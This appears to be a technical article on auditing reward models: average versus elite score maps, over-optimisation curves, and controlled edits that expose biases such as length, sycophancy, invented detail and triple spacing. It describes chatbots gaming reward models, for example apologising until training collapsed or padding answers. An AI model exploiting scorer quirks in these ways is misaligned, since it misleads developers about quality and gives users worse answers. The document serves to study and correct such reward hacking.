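The score can also rise along an axis when the scorer doesn't reward the property on that axis. Suppose a scorer gives half a point for every relevant fact and nothing for length. If short answers contain two facts on average and long answers contain six, the short cell will have a mean of 1 and the long cell a mean of 3. A scorer that counted only words could produce the same two means. The difference matters because a chatbot trained against the first scorer would add facts, while one trained against the second would add padding.

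Length and detail can also become confused during training, before anyone draws a map. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a case where informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length itself, and selecting for its score then gives longer answers that are no better. Some evidence that models use length in this way comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. It reports that smaller models relied more strongly on simple features such as length.

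A search can create this kind of slope even where ordinary responses have none. Suppose length and the number of facts are unrelated in a sample of ordinary answers. A search for high scores will still tend to fill each cell with answers that have as many facts as possible, and long answers have room for more. The elite map then rises with length while the average map is flat.

Adding the number of facts as a second axis helps separate the effect of length from that of fact count, if the generator can write long answers with few facts and short answers with many. But a 20-word answer can't contain ten facts, so part of the map will always be empty, and the two properties can't be separated there.

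A similar problem occurs inside a single cell. If a cell contains 90 responses with scores near 0 and 10 with scores near 3, its mean is about 0.3, which describes none of them. Its elite will almost certainly come from the group of ten. Those ten might all contain a table, or all answer the question in the first sentence, but the map wouldn't show this because it has no axis for either feature.

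Smaller cells would help, and Mouret and Clune have a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and divides them as the search goes on. But splitting a cell with 100 tries into ten cells with ten tries each lowers the expected best score per cell from 2.51 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, even if the responses are the same throughout. A finer elite map will therefore look worse almost everywhere at the same total effort, and this drop is not evidence about the scorer.

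### One classifier and two generators

The clearest demonstration of how much a map depends on the generator is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran MAP-Elites against an image classifier. The classifier had learned from labels rather than preferences, using ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The map had one cell for each class, and an image's score in a cell was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to that class.

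Nguyen and colleagues generated the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel started as random noise and changed independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. The direct encoding reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, while the indirect encoding reached 88.11% after 5,000.

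Both experiments used the same classifier, classes and search algorithm. Someone who had seen only the first map would have concluded that the classifier was hard to satisfy for most classes, when the problem was an unsuitable generator. An elite map made by asking one language model for rewrites has the same weakness, since a low score in a cell may only mean that the model writes such responses badly.

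The definition of the cells can also lower the scores. Even with the better encoding, the classifier had low confidence in the images in a band of cells for dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it was harder to fool about these animals because it had been trained on more photographs of them. They also suggest that the low scores could arise because ImageNet has many similar breeds and the classifier's confidences over all classes must add up to 1. To score highly as one breed of spaniel, an image must therefore look like that breed and unlike the others.

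A map of average scores also depends on which model generated the responses. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* estimated the average score of each of five language models on each of 4,000 prompts, using 32 responses per model. The differences between models could be predicted from the prompt alone well enough to help choose which model should answer it.

### High scores far from the training data

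Many of the highest-scoring images were static or abstract patterns that people couldn't recognise as the objects the classifier identified with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images and did not set out to fool the classifier. They also followed the classifier's gradients and found unrecognisable images that it classified with 99.99% confidence, so the result doesn't depend on MAP-Elites.

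The images shared some features with their classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A few resembled their class once the viewer knew the label. Many repeated the same element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly. The search had found features that distinguish a class from the other 999, but nothing required it to assemble them into an object.

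Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per class, though photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. The region for "baseball" extends far beyond any photograph of a baseball, and images deep inside it can get very high confidence even though the training data included nothing from that part of the space.

The same reasoning applies to reward models, at least in outline. The Bradley-Terry loss compares responses that somebody generated and labelled. For any other response, the network has to extrapolate. Most of those scores may be sensible, but a search keeps the highest, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. The text that only announced itself as a review of *Die Hard* was a small example of overrating.

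Retraining on such examples had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the images to the training data as a separate class, the network's median confidence in images from a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the generator. It assigned 45 of 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people evolve recognisable pictures with the same kind of encoding, to the new class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help a classifier of handwritten digits.

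A second scorer can catch some of these errors. GoogLeNet, a differently built network, gave the original label to only 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet, the classifier used in the main experiments. AlexNet gave the original label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. A second scorer is a useful check on an elite, but it's weaker when the search uses both scorers. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average confidence of three networks, they still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

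### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as selection for a reward model's score gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then drew $n$ responses to a prompt, kept the one a proxy scored highest, and looked up its gold score.

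The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far the selection had moved from the original language model's output, using

$$d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},\qquad R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where its predictions held. The distance grows slowly, from 2.43 for the best of 1,000 to 3.16 for the best of 60,000.

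Part of the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score is ordinary selection on noise. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent normal noise with mean 0, the expected true score of a response that the proxy scores at $\hat x$ is

$$\mu+(\hat x-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean true score. This changes the reading of the last row in the table of cells A and B. Suppose that the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both cells, and that A's wider spread comes entirely from noise. The noise in A then has a variance of 3, and A's elite, with an expected score of 5.02, has an expected true score of only 1.26. B has no noise, so its elite really is worth 3.51. But if the wide spread in A reflects real differences in quality, A's elite is better than B's by a point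 and a half. The map looks the same in both cases.

Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than it appears, but the true score still rises with the proxy's score. Noise alone therefore can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute it mostly to responses outside the range of the training data, where the proxy and the gold model agree less. This interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately. The gold model was also a neural network, so the curves show how the two models diverge but not any errors they share.

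Aouad and colleagues later studied how the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This square root rises by only 40% across the five-hundredfold range of data. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ clearly did not fit.

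In one theoretical model, the number of candidates worth comparing grows no faster than the number of relevant comparisons in the training data. Searching beyond that number mostly favours candidates that the learned reward model overrates. More computing time can therefore raise the scores in an elite map while making its elites less informative about what people want.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how a score that looks predictive during training can fail once a model optimises it. If the part of the score unrelated to quality behaves differently after deployment, optimisation can lower the share of acceptable outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The chatbot learned this and kept apologising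 until training collapsed.

### Why the extremes can still matter

Elite maps are still useful because training a chatbot against the same score will also push it toward strange high-scoring responses, and a sample of typical responses may contain none.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, have a simple model of this. A language model almost always writes a good answer, worth 0, but occasionally writes a bad one, worth −1. The judge model gives the good answer 0 as well but mistakenly gives every bad answer a positive score $\gamma$. If bad answers make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the output, then training against the judge with strength $\beta$ raises their share to

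$$\frac{\epsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, the judge's average score before training is 0.01 and the true average is −0.01, so an average map would not alarm a reader. Bad answers make up 60% of the output at $\beta=5$ and over 99% at $\beta=10$. An elite map would show a bad answer as soon as the search found one, and a person reading that answer would see the mistake.

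To find these errors, Dandapanthula and colleagues sample from a version of the model already trained against the judge, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs. They then use human ratings of those samples to correct the judge. Asking people to rate more ordinary responses is less efficient because only one in a hundred is bad. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), their method reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while corrections based on ordinary samples did not.

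Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that scoring mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. They assume that the true quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a random response averages 0.5. If the scorer reverses the order of the worst half and ranks the best half correctly, strong optimisation still approaches a quality of 1. If it reverses the best half instead, the same optimisation approaches 0.5, no better than a random response. They calculate that a scorer that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result under moderate optimisation.

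Scorers may well be least accurate in this region. Zhang and colleagues tested judge models that graded answers against a written checklist. With the initial checklists, the judge agreed with a stronger model on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The figure for stronger pairs is below 50% partly because ties counted as errors, and good responses often tie by satisfying the same items. Revising the checklists by comparing pairs of very good responses raised agreement on the stronger pairs to as much as 49.2%.

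The analysis assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, which rules out a bad response that scores highly because of one feature. It therefore supports paying attention to the top of the scale more than it supports trusting any particular elite. Training also may not reach the elites that a search found. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, and a search that swaps tokens freely can find strings that the chatbot would never write. The reply is most convincing when the map's generator is the same model that the developer intends to train.

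### Which map to use

The right map depends on what someone plans to do with the scores.

| Question | Suitable map | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the scorer usually give this kind of response? | Average map of responses from the model in use | Number of responses and spread of scores in each cell |
| What will picking the best of $n$ responses favour? | Map of the expected best of $n$, from the same model | The value of $n$ |
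| What might training against the score lead to? | Elite map, with the model to be trained as the generator | Tries per cell, repeated runs and the elites' full texts |
| Do people agree with the scorer? | Map of human ratings beside the scorer's map | Separate ratings for ordinary responses and elites |

Someone who uses a reward model to filter training data will mostly see ordinary responses, so an average map is enough unless the filter keeps only a very small share of top-scoring responses. The elite map is more useful to a developer about to start a long training run, though it needs the most supporting information.

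Mapping both the mean and the elite score from the same responses is often worthwhile. A cell with a low mean and a very high elite score contains one or a few responses that the scorer rates far above the rest. Reading the ten highest-scoring responses in that cell takes a few minutes and will often show whether they are unusually good or share some trick that raises their scores.

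## Testing a reading of the map with controlled edits

The ten highest-scoring responses in a cell may all end with a confident summary, but they probably have other things in common. To find out whether the summary raises the score, a researcher can delete it and score the response again. A controlled edit like this changes one property and leaves the rest alone. The matched images of people of different races and genders and the control search that separated padding from deception followed the same principle. All the scorers in this section are reward models.

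Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define how strongly a reward model $r$ favours an attribute $A$ as

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-r(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\big],$$

where the two responses in pair $i$ differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they have the attribute. Both answer the same prompt $x$, so the prompt's arbitrary constant cancels. Wang and colleagues also consider a simpler measure, which is the mean score of sampled responses with the attribute minus the mean of those without it. This is the difference between two cells of an average map. They don't use it because responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample. It also mixes the effect of the attribute with every other difference between the two groups.

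### Lengthening four answers

Suppose an average map of answers to household questions shows long answers scoring well above short ones. The researcher first writes down her suspicion as a testable claim, that doubling an answer's length raises its score. She then asks a language model to double the length of four short answers, and their scores rise by 1.2 points on average.

She then reads the rewrites to see what else changed, and finds that each has gained about three facts. So she makes two more versions of every answer. One is twice as long but has only the original facts, and the other adds the three facts but keeps the original length. These are the (invented) changes in score:

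| Question | Original score | Longer, new facts | Longer, same facts | Same length, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reheating rice | 0.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Removing a wine stain | −1.5 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Changing a tyre | 2.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Repotting a fern | 0.3 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Mean change | | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

With the facts held constant, the apparent length preference shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a judge would choose the longer answer drops from 77% to 55%. The standard error of the 0.2 is 0.12, so with four prompts she can't rule out an effect of zero. She needs more prompts, and they should be new, because a pattern usually looks stronger in the data that first suggested it.

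An elite is the best of many tries, so almost any edit to it, even an irrelevant one, will tend to lower its score. It is better to start from ordinary responses, or to compare each edit with an irrelevant edit of similar size.

### Five suspected biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. One of the recent models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The next subsection explains the simple internal correction that the last column of the table refers to.

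| Suspected bias | Test | Result before correction | Simple correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthen a correct answer and compare it with a wrong one | DeBERTa favours length; several newer models penalise it | Reduced the bias |
| Overconfidence | Put a hedging phrase before the answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer is hedged | Reduced the bias |
| Answer order | Move the correct option | Deviations of 2% to 28% across positions | Reduced the bias in three models |
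| Sycophancy | Add a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt | Models side with the user in 24% to 63% of cases | Also reduced helpful agreement |
| Model-specific style | Correlate scores with how typical a response is of each of ten language models | Average correlation of about 0.1, with some of 0.2 to 0.4 | Unsuitable, according to Fein and colleagues |

For the length test, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct answer (171 words) to each school maths problem. It then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. If length did not affect a reward model's scores, the short and long correct answers would outscore the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short correct answer but usually scored the long one above the wrong answer. Several newer models did worse with the long one. Their developers had trained them on data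 meant to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Skywork-Llama-8B is one of these overcorrected models, yet its scores on the RewardBench 2 responses had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. An average map of those responses would therefore tend to rise with length, even though lengthening a correct maths answer lowered its score. Perhaps the longer responses in the benchmark were better for other reasons, or perhaps the model treats length differently in mathematics. Either way, the map's slope would be a bad guide to how adding words changes a response's score.

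In the sycophancy test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest without any suggestion. When the user suggested the right answer, the model should have agreed every time, but DeBERTa did so in only 60% of cases. Some of its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore come from unstable scores. That explanation doesn't work for AllenAI's model, which agreed with 99.6% of right suggestions and 58% of wrong ones.

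The evidence on style is weaker because it comes from correlations in 4,800 existing responses, not from edits. Responses typical of one language model may also differ in quality from others in ways the analysis did not control for.

### Removing a direction

The correction works on the internal representation $h$, the list of numbers that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues average $h$ over examples with the unwanted property and over examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then replace $h$ with

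$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha=1$ removes everything along $p$. If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, the score gap between two responses falls from $w\cdot\Delta h$ to $w\cdot\Delta h-(p\cdot\Delta h)(w\cdot p)$, where $\Delta h$ is the difference between their representations. This helps if the bias lies mostly along $p$ and little else does.

Editing a reward model can make it worse, as a test of stated confidence shows. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred rating tracked whether it had chosen correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. In that model, the directions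 presumably carried useful information about correctness along with any bias.

Together, the length, order and hedging corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction also carried over to choosing the best of 64 responses to everyday prompts, where the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

On that task it beat an external correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the length bias as the average score of responses of similar length and subtracts it. This in effect subtracts the average map, so if long answers score well partly because they contain more facts, the correction removes some of the credit for those facts. The correction still improved results on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

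### BiasReducer and the covariance with an attribute

The internal correction requires someone to name the bias in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares corrections for a list of attributes and uses each new dataset to determine which to apply.

They first train an encoder that turns internal representations into a set of numbers, with one number $z_a$ reserved for each attribute $a$. For length, the encoder learns from natural differences in word count and from rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. A separate term captures changes common to all the rewrites, so that the encoder doesn't mistake the rewriter's habits for length. Liu and colleagues then calculate $C_a=\operatorname{Cov}(h,z_a)$ and edit the last layer's weights:

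$$w_a(\lambda)=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

Liu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator. The score is $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, so $w\cdot C_a$ is the covariance between the score and the attribute. Multiplying both sides by $C_a$ shows that the edit leaves $1-\lambda$ of this covariance, so setting $\lambda=1$ removes all of it. For each attribute, they choose the $\lambda$ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.

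For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by their covariance with the score, and again by how much each edit would change the scores. They add the two ranks and apply the edits with the best combined rank. This requires responses and scores but no human preferences.

The covariance comes from ordinary responses, and the rewrites only help define the attribute, so this measure of dependence is closer to a slope on an average map than to the result of a controlled edit. If longer answers are also better in the data, the edit to the reward model will remove some of the reward for quality. The accuracy limit is the main protection against removing too much.

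The version that combines several edits still raised accuracy, averaged over five reward models, by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. The last gain is the hardest to interpret because Arena-StyleConflict consists of pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice, so overcorrecting for style could also raise accuracy there. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 20.3% to 56.1%, which is only a little better than guessing.

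Liu and colleagues also report that chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less sycophantic and were judged similar in quality. This need not contradict the finding that sycophancy resists linear correction, because an edit could reduce both wrong and helpful agreement.

### Explanations that pass two edits

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation, which they call a mechanism, is a short description of a behaviour, such as answering the question before giving context. They test each mechanism with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer mechanisms that pass both tests.

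This training raised the share of mechanisms that passed both tests from 32% to 48% for the reward model FsfairX, which scored the invented "autumn hormone" above the correct answer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time. Across all the reward models and explainers, the trained versions reached between 38% and 48%, so most explanations still failed.

Passing isn't very strong evidence either, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of useless mechanisms would pass both tests by luck. The true figure could be higher. A response that scored unusually well probably did so partly because of its exact wording, so changing it will tend to lower the score. Similarly, changing a low-scoring response will tend to raise its score. Running random edits through both tests would give a suitable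 baseline.

He and colleagues sampled 50 response pairs to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the mechanisms that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these into six candidates. The table shows how each candidate would change one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", given in response to a question about an updated model.

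| Candidate mechanism | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and uses more formal wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier 68% accuracy from the question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" |
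| Quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

These are best treated as hypotheses. The reward model presumably agreed with people on most of the 50 pairs, which would leave few pairs to learn from. Two of the candidates are also nearly opposite, since one makes the answer firmer and the other adds a caveat, though both could be right on different prompts.

He and colleagues then inserted such behaviours into rejected responses and added the edited responses to the training data. This raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the inserted behaviours account for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

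### Searching over hypotheses

MAP-Elites searches over responses, so one strange response with a high score can take a cell. Wang and colleagues search over descriptions of attributes, such as "Triple spaces between words." An attribute does well only if adding it to many responses raises their average score. To exclude qualities that deserve a higher score, the search also requires that a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without the attribute.

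For each of 20 topics, a language model looks at scored responses and proposes attributes. The program tests these with rewrites, keeps those with the best combinations of high reward and low judge preference, and asks for variations on the survivors. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. The triple-space attribute developed as follows:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's preference for it |
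|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the score, but variations on them led to one that raised it. The idea came from a typo in one sampled response. Someone designing a behaviour space probably wouldn't have chosen spacing as an axis.

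The search produced 17 candidates from seven topics. On new prompts, with a stricter statistical threshold, ten still had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. For questions about made-up events, the search also favoured unsourced quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invented detail and tested for it. Adding false but plausible details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points, but the judge chose the version with them only 16% of the time.

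Repeated rounds of variation seemed to work better than testing the same number of attributes (320) in one round, but each setup had only one run. The first proposals also depend on which responses are sampled. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the language model detected them best if some responses had the attribute and others didn't, because it could then compare the two groups.

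### What else a rewrite changes

The main objection to controlled edits is that rewriting one property usually changes others. In an example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the mechanism being tested is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a confused response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original had suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also supplied the correct answer. The opposite edit is more informative because it moved a correct answer to the end of its paragraph and kept it correct. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

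He and colleagues reduce such problems by locating the phrases that show the behaviour and centring each edit on them. Two judge models gave these edits average quality ratings above 9 out of 10. However, one of the judges had also written the edits, and an edit can be rated highly even if it introduces a change like the one in the cattle example.

Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies because they expected the models' unintended changes to differ. This protects against changes peculiar to one model, but not against changes that all three make. To save money, they also compared each rewrite with the untouched original instead of comparing two rewrites. Much weaker models had written many of the originals, so any general polish from the rewriter would look like an effect of the attribute. However, they instructed the rewriters not to make such improvements, and the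 effects of attributes like triple spacing are hard to attribute to polish.

Fein and colleagues' cleanest edit is in their hedging test, which puts a fixed phrase before an otherwise identical answer. Their length test uses a language model to expand the text, so clarity may change along with length. BiasReducer's separate term for rewriting artifacts can capture changes common to all rewrites, but not changes that always accompany one attribute. If lengthening always makes a text more repetitive, the encoder cannot separate repetition from length.

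Some properties can't be changed without changing others. Lengthening an answer, for example, either lowers its density of facts or requires adding new ones. "The effect of length alone" therefore has no single meaning, and researchers have to report what the edit held constant.

### Where maps and edits complement each other

An average effect can hide a preference that depends on another property. If emphasis adds a point to the scores of long answers and subtracts a point from those of short ones, its average effect may be zero, and a search over single attributes would discard it. A map with length and emphasis as axes would show the reversal. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts. A map can also include combinations of properties that ordinary samples rarely contain.

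Open-ended hypotheses are much better at finding preferences that a map has no axis for, as the triple spaces and invented quotations show. Internal corrections don't help find these preferences, because they start from properties that someone has already named.

A researcher can also combine the two approaches by rewriting ordinary responses from one cell so that they fall in the next, then recording the average change in score at each boundary. If long cells score one point higher than short ones but lengthening edits add only 0.2 points, most of that difference comes from something other than added words, and the researcher should use the next edit to test what that is.
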